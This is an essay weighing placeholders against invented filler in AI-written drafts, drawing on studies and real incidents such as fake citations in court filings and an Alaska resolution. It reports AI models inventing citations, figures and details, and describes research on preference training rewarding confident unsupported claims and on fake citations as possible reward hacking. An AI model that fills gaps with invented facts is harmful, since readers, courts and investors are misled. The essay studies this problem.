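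Afterwards, the same people ranked urgency as the most important factor. A rule based on these rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on the choices themselves. Lai and colleagues call this a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong, since urgency only narrowly beat effort in the rankings (average positions of 2.06 and 2.18). Neither rule did much better than always guessing the more common choice, which would have been right 55.2% of the time.

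If people turn to AI to avoid work, they may dislike a draft that leaves some of it to them, such as looking up the churn rate to replace a placeholder when the AI could have invented 4.2%. But a draft with placeholders still saves them the writing, which may be the part they wanted to avoid. The study doesn't show which draft people would choose, because its participants never saw one. It does suggest that asking people whether they want placeholders is a poor way to predict that choice.

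### How much people edit

People also say they would edit AI drafts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a study of people revising AI text to suit their own style, only three participants said they would use such text in future without editing it.

Records of what people do are less reassuring. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied a one-click tool for writing cover letters that the job site Freelancer.com introduced in 2023. Workers submitted over 75% of the AI-assisted letters within a minute of clicking, and about 5% after five minutes or more. The study measured elapsed time, not what workers changed, but a minute leaves little time to check facts. Workers who had tailored their letters more closely before the tool was introduced tended to take longer. Letters that took longer also won more jobs, although workers may have spent more time on the jobs that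 suited them.

One of the reprinted letters shows how an employer's requirement can turn into a claim that it has been met. The employer wanted a scrolling section for a website and said that it had to work on a demo site. The AI-assisted letter proposes a method and states that it "works on the demo site". The worker may have tested the method, but the tool, which writes letters at one click, had not.

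In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) found something similar when 17 people tried an early version of an email app. Participants built 30% of their replies entirely from AI suggestions and made no edits. They picked those suggestions sentence by sentence, so they made more decisions than someone who accepts a whole page. The emails were simulated, which gave participants little reason to be careful. When they did edit, they mostly cut or moved text, and changed details much less often.

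Light editing can leave both placeholders and invented filler in the final document. Suppose 100 people receive a draft: 30 send it unread, 50 read it once and 20 check every fact. If one reading is enough to notice a bracket, a placeholder gets through 30 times. Invented filler gets through 80 times, because the 50 who read it once see nothing wrong. If everyone sent their drafts unread, both would get through every time, and the choice between them would depend only on which does more harm.

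### Complaints in both directions

In *AI replying with [Your Name]*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, a developer complained that Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, sometimes put "[Your Name]" or "[Your Store Name]" in its messages despite instructions not to use placeholders for names. Another had tried "every possible" instruction without success. Someone suggested automatically deleting anything in brackets, but a third developer pointed out that this sometimes left sentences that made no sense. The most useful advice was to give the model the name with each question, since the software could supply it.

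These developers have good reason to be annoyed if their software sends each reply straight to a customer. In that case, a sentence that needs no name would be better than one with a bracketed placeholder or an invented name.

Complaints about invented details are harder to find. One comes from *LaMPost* (2022), a test of an email-writing tool for adults with dyslexia. The tool offered a participant a rewritten passage that mentioned "that nice patio you were telling me about", though his text hadn't mentioned a patio. He rejected that version, but wondered where the patio had come from and whether he would catch the next piece of "wrong info".

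He could object to the patio only because he noticed it, and an invented detail like that is much easier to miss than "[Your Name]". A company that counts complaints could therefore conclude that placeholders are the bigger problem, even if its product invents details far more often.

### How preference training could favour filler

To train a model on people's preferences, developers collect pairs of answers and record which one a rater chose. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

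*P*(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The main model then learns to write answers that score highly. The truth of an answer affects its score only if it affects what raters choose.

Suppose one draft of the customer report contains [CHURN RATE, Q3] and the other gives 4.2%. To a rater who doesn't check where the figure came from, the second draft looks complete and the first doesn't. The check is easy in this case because the rater only has to notice that the user supplied no data. If the user had attached 40 pages of records, the rater would have to search them all.

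In a hypothetical case, raters who don't check the details choose the draft with invented filler 80% of the time, and raters who do check always choose the one with placeholders. If 20% of raters check, filler wins 64% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on them learns to score it about 0.58 higher. Filler wins most comparisons as long as fewer than 37.5% of raters check.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, give an example of this happening in training. They studied small Llama models that gave shopping advice, trained on ratings made straight after each conversation. Another language model stood in for the customers. The table shows what one of the models told customers when it had no information about the feature they wanted:

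| What the model said about the unknown feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks it | 16.8% | 5.8% |

Training nearly eliminated the model's statements of uncertainty, which are the closest equivalent here to leaving a placeholder. The researchers also estimated the probability the model assigned to each statement, and concluded that training had made its answers reflect those probabilities less reliably, rather than making the probabilities less accurate. Commercial developers train for honesty as well as satisfaction, so the size of the change is weak evidence about current products.

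The effect also depends on who does the rating. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people comparing AI search tools. According to *SciArena* (2025), a similar project in which researchers compare answers about scientific papers, these users favoured answers with more citations whether or not the citations supported the claims. The researchers voting in SciArena preferred citations that supported the claims.

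Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena choices in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* and found that researchers slightly preferred fewer citations, after allowing for length and content. In a second set of 169 comparisons, expert raters marked answers down when the in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Both groups had access to the sources, but they were also specialists, so access may not explain why they were harder to impress.

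Developers can also decide some of the preferences in advance. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes 1,220 preference pairs for legal questions. The pairs always rank declining to answer above attempting an answer when the supplied documents don't contain it, and rank an attempt higher when they do. The same rule would suit the customer report, since it would reward a placeholder when the user hasn't supplied the churn rate and penalise one when the rate is in the attached file.

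### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

A fake citation is invented filler where a source should be, and it looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether models produce fake citations because training has rewarded answers that look well supported. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi registered the predictions and statistical tests before questioning any model.

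The study used 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but rarely cited sources, and a third had no correct source. Twelve open-weight models answered the questions, covering three model families at four stages of training: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; a version that has also learned to imitate example answers; a version trained on preferences; and the final release.

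Changing only the prompt gave the clearest result. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of the trained models' answers containing a fake one rose from 34% to 74% (or from 32% to 57% in the analysis exactly as registered). A prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources raised the share only to about 45%, so length doesn't explain most of the effect. Asking the base models for citations lowered their share from 9% to under 1%, mainly because they stopped citing anything. When Naboulsi added three more models, one base model instead invented more citations when asked for them.

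Training also raised the overall rate of fake citations. For the rarely cited sources, the share of answers with one rose from 5% in the base models to 57% in the final releases. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for these sources, because inventing a source would help most when a model can't recall a real one. But the rate rose about as fast for well-known sources. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With the three extra models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly steeper for well-known sources.

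The timing of the rise also counts against preference training as the main cause. After the models learned to imitate example answers, the odds of a fake citation were already about 10 times those of the base model. They were 17 times the base model's odds after preference training and no higher in the final release. Preference training may therefore have strengthened a tendency the models had already learned from the examples.

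Naboulsi also built a crude evaluator that scored only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, and not whether they existed. It preferred the final model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, with nearly all of the pairs tied. The evaluator was rewarding the number of citations, and an evaluator that counted filled-in facts would similarly favour invented filler over placeholders. This result shows what a careless reward could favour, but not that any developer used one.

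Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". A model that was only following instructions would also supply citations when asked, even if it had none. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fake citations change too. The percentages are also rough because a language model identified the fakes, and one in five of its flags was wrong in a hand-checked sample.

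### First choices and second thoughts

Someone who picks the filled draft might regret it after learning that nobody had measured the 4.2%. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who ran the shopping experiment, tested for this kind of regret with 200 people in *RLHS*. Participants asked a chatbot about products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

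People initially rated the two models almost equally. The average rating of the model trained on immediate satisfaction then fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65. The other model, trained on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account, barely changed, going from 3.69 to 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product, was 64% for the first model and 23% for the second.

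A similar experiment on drafts could have four steps:

1. Each participant plays a manager at a made-up company and gets a folder of records, which contains most of the facts that a report needs but not all of them.
2. They see two drafts that differ only in having placeholders or invented details, and choose the one they would rather work from.
3. The researchers give them one of the two at random to finish and send. They record how long it takes and how many placeholders or false details remain.
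4. The participants learn which details were invented, what the true figures were and what they left unfixed. They then choose again for the next report.

Comparing the choices in steps 2 and 4 would show how far first impressions mislead people. If 30% of people switched from filler to placeholders and 10% switched the other way, about 80 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Step 3 uses random assignment because careful people may be more likely to choose placeholders, which would otherwise make placeholders look safer than they are.

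Step 4 would need careful wording, since almost anyone will object to a figure once a researcher calls it invented. An email from a colleague asking where the 4.2% came from would be a fairer way to reveal the problem. The researchers could also add a draft with marked filler, and a second group who had asked only for a sample page and so should have little reason to change their minds.

Some managers might still choose the filled draft in step 4, perhaps because they find it easier to correct a finished page than to complete an unfinished one. The case for placeholders would then depend more on the harm to the investors who read the report but don't get to choose a draft in either step.

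## Published documents in which placeholders or filler were never replaced

In 2023, an Ohio newspaper published a match report with two placeholders still in it. The following year, Alaska's education department published references to studies that don't exist, and a spokesperson called them placeholders. That autumn, an expert witness in Minnesota typed placeholders into his notes, and a chatbot replaced them with invented references, which were then filed in a federal court.

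| | Columbus Dispatch | Alaska education department | *Kohls v. Ellison* (Minnesota) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stayed in | Two placeholders for team mascots | References to four nonexistent studies | References to two nonexistent articles |
| Who should have caught it | The newspaper, whose rules required it to verify AI text | The department | The expert who signed the document and the lawyers who filed it |
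| Who did | Readers | A reporter, although the commissioner says she had already noticed | The opposing lawyers |
| How long it took | Less than two weeks | Unclear, but the department changed the online version only after the reporter asked | Two weeks |
| Known cost | Mockery, and a pause in using the software | Public embarrassment | The judge refused to consider the expert's evidence |

### The missing mascots

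The Columbus Dispatch published a report of a school soccer match on 19 August 2023. According to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023), the report opened with a 2-1 win for "The Worthington Christian WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT" over "the Westerville North LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT".

LedeAI, the software that wrote the report, fills in templates written by people and isn't a generative model. Its co-founder, Jay Allred, described the process in a 2023 radio interview, On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The software takes a result from ScoreStream, a service where fans often record the scores, and identifies the kind of game, such as a blowout or a comeback. It then picks a template for that kind of game and fills in the variables. Allred said that bugs in the custom code his company had written for Gannett, the chain that owns the Dispatch, left a variable in the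 text where a mascot's name belonged.

Allred also said that one person had written every word in the database and two others had checked it. Their checks couldn't have caught this mistake, because a template is supposed to contain variables. Someone had to read the finished story to catch it. The Dispatch's principles required it to verify AI-generated content before using it, but Gannett didn't answer when Axios asked whether its newsrooms had reviewed the reports.

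Readers could still see who had played and what the score was. If the software had guessed "Tigers", hardly anyone outside the school would have noticed. The placeholders mainly harmed the newspaper. *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, a CNN report carried by KSL the same month, describes the mockery on social media and says Gannett had paused LedeAI in every local market that used it. The Dispatch added a note to several stories saying it had corrected "errors in coding, programming or style".

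Much of the mockery concerned another report, published the previous day, on an American football game. It named no players and used the phrase "close encounter of the athletic kind". Allred admitted that a person had written the phrase and that it had been in the software for years. His interviewer found more than 140 articles from 2023 with the same phrase or a similar one on Richland Source, the small news site where Allred's team first used LedeAI. The phrase seems to have attracted little attention until a larger newspaper printed it.

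Allred wondered what would have happened if the stories had been about arrests. In an arrest report, filler would do far more harm than a placeholder, because an invented name for the suspect could belong to a real person.

### Leftover template text on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists unedited fill-in-the-blank instructions among the habits typical of chatbots, according to a blog summary in Erkan's Field Diary's *Wikipedia discussion* (2025). The guide is advice, not policy, and it warns that text with these signs isn't always AI-generated; people also forget to fill in templates.

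In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a separate rule that lets administrators delete some AI-generated pages without the usual seven-day discussion. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* gives the rule's title as "LLM-generated pages without human review" (an LLM is a large language model). According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, one ground for deletion is text the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your article about…". The rule treats this as a sign that the submitter hadn't even proofread the page. An unfilled "[date of birth]" in a biography would suggest the same.

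English Wikipedia tightened its rules in March 2026 to bar editors from using AI to generate or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit their own writing or translate from Wikipedias in other languages. A leftover placeholder can therefore now be evidence that someone broke a rule, when previously it suggested only carelessness. Once editors have determined that someone has a history of AI use, Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* allows others to undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing them, and to propose deleting any page to which nobody else has contributed much.

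Volunteers could therefore remove a writer's other text, even correct text, partly because the writer left placeholder brackets unfilled. That seems hard on the writer, but volunteers have limited time, and someone who missed a bracket in the first paragraph probably didn't check the references either.

National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York case in which a lawyer's brief contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". In August 2025, the magistrate judge treated the line as evidence that the lawyer had let others do his work. In June 2026, another judge found leftover prompts alongside nonexistent cases in later filings for the same client. These remnants gave the judges a visible reason to distrust the rest of the text, though they aren't placeholders because they don't mark a missing fact.

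### Alaska's revised resolution

The Alaskan document was a resolution for the state's board of education. It directed the education department to write a model policy for restricting cellphones in schools. Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024), a report by the Alaska Beacon, compares two versions of the resolution.

The department posted the first version on its website before the board met in October 2024. Four of its six references were to studies that don't exist. Those references included the names of real journals and links that led to other articles. For instance, the link for a study called "Banning mobile phones improves student performance" led to an article called "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook".

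Deena Bishop, the state's education commissioner, said that she had noticed the error before the meeting and sent the board correct references. The board adopted the resolution. But the corrected version, which Bishop said was the one the board voted on, still mentioned a nonexistent 2019 study attributed to the American Psychological Association. The resolution used this study to support a claim that students in schools with cellphone restrictions had less stress and did better academically.

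The department's new reference for that claim led to a real study, but the study was about mental health, not academic results, and it found no direct correlation between cellphone use and depression or loneliness. The correction arguably made the problem harder to spot. Readers can tell immediately that a link to an article about Facebook is wrong, but they have to read the mental health study to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

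Whoever made the correction looked for a source to fit the claim instead of changing the claim. A sentence like "Welcome emails reduce churn [SOURCE NEEDED]" carries the same risk. The Beacon found a researcher, Melissa DiMartino, whose published study showed that smartphones affect well-being and how well students understand a course. Her participants were college students, so a sentence about college students could have cited her honestly.

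The department's explanation changed as the Beacon asked more questions. When the reporter asked about AI, the spokesperson, Bryan Zadalis, wrote that many of the sources "were placeholders during the drafting process" while staff reviewed the final ones. Bishop later said she had used generative AI to create the citations and that the department had posted a first draft by mistake. Zadalis then wrote that he had drafted the resolution himself and that Bishop had put it into an AI platform to see whether it could find more sources.

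These accounts could all be true. An AI tool might have suggested references that the officials meant to check, and someone might then have posted the page too soon. But a person who asks for additional sources wants real ones, so the officials may have begun calling the references placeholders only after learning they were false. In either case, the published references were invented filler.

Bishop said there was "nothing nefarious" about the mistakes and that they had done no discernible harm. That may be right, but Zadalis described using such placeholders as a process that "many of us have grown accustomed to". If the department often drafts this way, it could easily publish invented references again.

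### How "[cite]" became two invented articles

Minnesota restricts sharing political deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people, before an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, sued to overturn the law. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, defended it, and on 1 November 2024 his office filed a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes by Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford University. Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, but it cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

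Hancock later described to the court how this had probably happened. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* reprints much of his account:

1. He outlined his points in Microsoft Word and typed "[cite]" where he still had to add a reference.
2. For two paragraphs, he pasted the points into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a request such as "draft a short paragraph based on the following points".
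3. GPT-4o wrote the paragraphs and put an invented reference in each, in place of "[cite]".
4. He pasted the paragraphs back into Word and then, by his account, edited the substance of the declaration extensively.
5. Since "[cite]" had gone from both paragraphs, nothing reminded him to add the real references, and he overlooked the invented ones.

Searching for "[cite]" is a good way to find unfinished work as long as only the author can remove the marker. After GPT-4o removed it, a search of those paragraphs would have found nothing, just as if Hancock had added the references himself. He could have counted the markers before and after using the model, or told it to leave bracketed text unchanged.

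Hancock said he knew both of the articles he had meant to cite, but his markers didn't include the authors' names. He had co-written one of the articles and had already cited it two paragraphs earlier. Including the names would have left GPT-4o much less to invent.

Even the real article may not have supported Hancock's claim. His notes said that deepfake videos are more likely to be believed, and he told the court that the article explains why people may trust misleading video more than words. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024), Kohls and Franson's lawyers quoted a passage from the article saying that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and argued that the article only speculates that deepfakes could have a greater impact. The lawyers had good reason to read the article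 unsympathetically, but the passage is weaker than the claim in Hancock's notes. A "[cite]" after a sentence makes it look as though only the reference is missing, even if the claim itself is unsupported.

The same lawyers had found the invented references. One was to a supposed 2023 article, "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior", and its link didn't work, according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*. By the lawyers' account, they asked the court on 15 November to exclude the declaration, and a law professor with no part in the case confirmed the problem four days later. Ellison's office said it learned of the fakes from its opponents, and on 27 November it asked permission to file a corrected declaration.

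### The ruling and the appeal

On 10 January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration, writing that the fake citations had shattered his credibility with the court (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*). She called his explanation "helpful, thorough, and plausible" and didn't think he had cited fake sources on purpose. But she wouldn't consider any of his evidence, so she also rejected the corrected version.

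She was troubled that he hadn't run the references through software for a statement made under penalty of perjury, as he normally does for academic articles. She didn't object to his using AI for research. She also reminded Ellison's lawyers that they were personally responsible for what they filed, and suggested that they may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked what it wrote.

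This did little harm to the state's case. Provinzino accepted a declaration from the state's other expert, and on the same day she refused to block the law while the case continued. The harm to Hancock was mostly to his reputation.

On 9 February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld the judge's refusal to block the law. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson lost because she had waited 16 months to ask for the block. Kohls and Franson had already won the argument about the invented references, so the appeal didn't revisit it. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page the institute has kept up to date, reports that the appeals court refused to rehear the case. The case is now on hold for possible coordination with a similar challenge by X Corp.

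The appeal did, however, depend partly on a video losing its parody label when it was shared, and marked filler can lose its label in the same way. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning. Kohls had labelled his fake video of Kamala Harris as a parody, so the judges found that the law didn't cover it. Elon Musk then shared the video without saying it was a parody, and Franson reshared his post. The judges thought the law arguably did cover what she had shared, because a reasonable person could have taken it for real.

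Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told CBS News that an app he was using to polish a paper had inserted a fake citation. The citation got through several layers of peer review before one editor noticed it, according to the CBS article *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that in a Louisiana case, a law clerk found made-up quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

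### "It was a placeholder" as an explanation

Hancock's placeholder was "[cite]", and he said he never noticed the invented citations that replaced it. Zadalis, the Alaskan spokesperson, called the nonexistent studies themselves placeholders. Taken literally, Zadalis's explanation is more damaging than Hancock's, because it implies that someone at the department knew the references weren't final and left them in a document that would go to the public.

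Either explanation may be true, but there is little proof of either. An earlier saved version of the document, the chat with the AI system, or a list of items still to be filled in would help. Hancock gave the court a reconstruction and said he couldn't remember exactly what he had typed. The opposing lawyers pointed out that ChatGPT keeps logs of past conversations and asked Ellison's office to have him preserve his. The office passed the request to Hancock's own lawyer. Provinzino ruled without relying on any logs, and she didn't need them because she would have excluded the declaration even for an innocent mistake.

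His account is still fairly convincing. An author with a suitable paper of his own has no obvious reason to invent a different one, and a model given "[cite]" could easily treat it as an instruction. Techdirt also found his account believable, but thought the mistake unacceptable in a court document.

The Alaskan explanation has less support. The Beacon's report mentions no earlier draft that marked the references as provisional. One of the nonexistent studies also remained after the correction, which would be surprising if the staff had kept a list of placeholders to replace.

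A New York judge rejected another explanation for fake citations in a case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). The judge ordered a lawyer to give a full account of how she had drafted two briefs, and she described her "typical" process, in which she checks each citation by hand. The judge concluded that she obviously hadn't done so, because any such check would have exposed the fakes, and fined her $2,500.

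A Texas lawyer told another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, that her citations came from public databases. The judges searched those databases and found none of the citations. She also had to pay $2,500. Legal Newsline's *AI hallucinations in Dallas lawyer's brief lead to sanctions* quotes the court as saying that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

Neither lawyer said the citations were placeholders. If one had, a judge could have checked the claim by asking for the document's version history and looking for bracketed placeholders in earlier drafts.

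Officials elsewhere have explained invented sources differently. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes a May 2025 US government report on children's health that cited nonexistent studies. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues". In April 2026, South Africa withdrew a draft policy on AI after people found that at least six of its 67 sources were invented. The minister responsible said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

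The term "placeholder" is closer to "formatting issues" than to the minister's answer, because both terms make an invention sound like unfinished typing. A manager who sent investors an invented churn rate of 4.2% might later say it was only a placeholder. That could truthfully describe the manager's intent, but it wouldn't have helped the investors.

### Why the number of known cases can't show how often drafts escape

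It's tempting to count the known cases of each kind and conclude that the rarer one is safer. But a case becomes known only if somebody notices the problem and makes it public:

known cases = drafts × escape rate × share of escapes that become public

Publicly known cases can make placeholders look riskier than invented filler even when filler is published more often. Suppose companies write 1,000 reports with placeholders and 1,000 with invented filler, then publish 50 with the placeholders still in them and 400 with the filler still in them. If 40% of the published placeholder cases but only 2% of the filler cases become publicly known, people would know of 20 placeholder cases and eight filler cases. Placeholders would look 2.5 times as risky, although filler was left in eight times as often.

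These numbers are hypothetical, but a large audit of medical papers shows how many invented references can go unnoticed. Topaz began the audit after his own experience with the fake citation. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that his team checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. It found 4,046 apparently invented references in 2,810 papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers at the time of the audit, so a count based on publishers' notices would have found only about 45 of them.

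The audit was possible because a program can look up an article's title. The team counted a reference as invented if its title appeared in none of four large databases. No database lists the true churn rate of every company, so nobody could audit invented business figures this way. The audit also can't show how many of the invented references began as a "[cite]" in somebody's notes.

Whether an invention becomes public depends heavily on who reads it. Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check each other's citations, and judges check them as part of their work, which may be one reason so many known cases come from courts. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 examples of AI errors in court documents, 1,116 of them from the US, according to the Straits Times. But he relies partly on other people's submissions, so his counts may reflect where his contributors are as well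 as where lawyers make mistakes.

Readers who already know the facts can sometimes spot invented filler. A June 2026 post in Techdirt's *hallucinations* section describes a website that had quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in two months. The group could tell that none of them existed because it knows its own staff, but most of the site's readers couldn't have known. When no one with such knowledge reads a document, filler can last for decades, as the invented patients in the Canadian medical journal did.

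Publicity can also make invented content seem more common than it is. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, which trains people to edit Wikipedia, describes running an AI detector on 3,078 articles. The detector flagged 178, and about half the organisation's staff spent a month checking them. Having heard so much about AI hallucinations, they expected many fake sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any.

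Published placeholders also go uncounted. A reader who finds [CHURN RATE, Q3] in a company newsletter may ignore it, or may tell the company, which corrects the page without a public notice. The Dispatch's mascot placeholders became famous partly because people were already laughing at its other match reports.

To compare how often placeholders and filler reach publication, researchers would need to follow a set of drafts from the start, record which ones contained either, and check every detail in the published versions. The medical audit came closest to the last step and found invented references in about one paper in 880. But most of the audited papers may never have had a missing reference, so the figure doesn't measure how often an invented reference survives once it is in a draft.

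## What reviewers and automatic checks catch

Someone usually reads a draft before it goes out, and how much that person catches depends partly on how finished the draft looks. In 2026, Atlassian, which sells software for office teams, asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for cutting the number of requests to an IT help desk. Each person saw one of three versions:

- a rough version
- a polished version, with tidy grammar, formatting and business language from an AI tool
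- the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback

Every version of the proposal had the same two basic flaws. It had no plan for getting employees to use the self-help website it would build, and it measured success by visits to the site when it should have counted help-desk requests.

People who saw the unlabeled polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan than those who saw the rough one, and 15% less likely to notice the bad measure. Atlassian gives only these relative drops, so the experiment doesn't show how many flaws a typical reviewer misses. The 22% could mean that detection fell from 90% to 70% or from 10% to 8%. Skimming doesn't explain the result, because people spent 62% more time on the polished version.

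Atlassian says the label almost entirely cancelled the effect. The share of reviewers who thought the draft was close to final fell from 37% to 21%, and people became as willing to criticise it as the rough version. But the label came with a request for feedback, which alone might have had much the same effect.

These were flaws in a plan, which a reviewer can find by reasoning, for example by working out that a website needs visitors. Reasoning alone can't show that an invented churn rate of 4.2% is false. An "Early Draft" label on the customer report might make a reader more suspicious, but it wouldn't identify which figure to suspect. A placeholder such as [CHURN RATE, Q3] marks the exact figure. It may also make readers more suspicious of the whole page, as a label might, though Atlassian didn't test that.

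Polish made little difference to managers or to people over 45, and Atlassian concludes that experience protects reviewers. Experience helped less in a medical experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating they believed came from an AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Like invented filler, a suggested rating is a specific detail in a slot, so it is a closer comparison than a weak business plan.

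### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

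Human review can do much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. A placeholder shows the reviewer where a fact is missing.

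### Templates that start blank or pre-filled

Some medical templates leave a field blank for each finding. Others start with the normal finding already written, and the doctor changes it if the patient is different. Microsoft's *Using fill in fields*, a help page for radiology software, explains that template writers can give a field default text or leave it empty.

A pre-filled sentence such as "The gallbladder is normal" saves dictation and will be right for most patients. But until somebody looks at the gallbladder, the sentence is unsupported, and readers can't tell that from the page. It therefore carries much the same risk as invented filler.

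The most direct comparison of free dictation with pre-filled templates is a 2012 study by the radiologist C. Matthew Hawkins, listed in the systematic review *Structured reporting in radiology*. Pre-filling by itself did not change the error rate or dictation time.

Template design seems to matter. Hawkins, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports*, checked 644 reports against the recorded dictation after their department adopted carefully designed templates. The share of reports that kept a template sentence contradicting the radiologist's dictation fell from 3.9% before the change to 0.8% after it, even though the new templates could still include pre-filled text. Other changes in the department may have contributed, since this was a before-and-after comparison.

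Comparing a report with its dictation reveals contradictions, but not findings that nobody checked. If a radiologist never looked at the gallbladder and said nothing about it, the template's "normal" would stay in the report without contradicting the recording.

To find that kind of error, someone has to watch the doctor. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers follow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits. The doctors thought the study was about how they used their time. Among examinations the observers could have seen, they confirmed only 53.2% of the body systems listed in the notes. They confirmed 38.5% of the systems that the notes recorded the doctor as asking about. That second figure is low partly because doctors often wrote that "all other" systems were negative,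 and it rises to 54.2% when those statements are excluded.

The unsupported entries were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, 3 of 55 recorded abdominal or genitourinary examinations lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Berdahl and colleagues suspect that automatically filled text was the cause, but they had no blank templates to compare with the records. US rules also tied payment to documentation, which gave doctors another reason to record more than they had actually done.

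Sentences copied from earlier notes can go uncorrected in a similar way. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied text in 173 intensive care notes and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. One note included "No new imaging", copied from a note two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans in the past 24 hours. The study didn't check newly typed text, so it can't show that copying is worse than typing, but it does show that plausible sentences often go uncorrected even where mistakes can hurt someone.

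### Software that refuses an unfinished note

Some medical record systems check for leftover placeholders instead of relying on the doctor to notice them. Axxess' *Template Validations* describes a hospice system in which template authors put asterisks around whatever the clinician must supply, as in `Dr. Doe gave a verbal order on *date* to admit *patient name*`. The system won't save the note while any asterisks remain. DoctorNow's *Completing a Progress Note* describes a system that marks each gap with three asterisks and won't let a doctor sign the note until they have dealt with every one.

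Blocking the signature on an incomplete note is probably better than blocking the save. If a patient interrupts a nurse halfway through an Axxess note, the nurse has to fill every gap or risk losing the work, and may type anything to clear the asterisks. A DoctorNow user can leave the note unsigned and finish it later. Signing is a sensible point to block because nobody can edit a DoctorNow note after signing it, only add to it.

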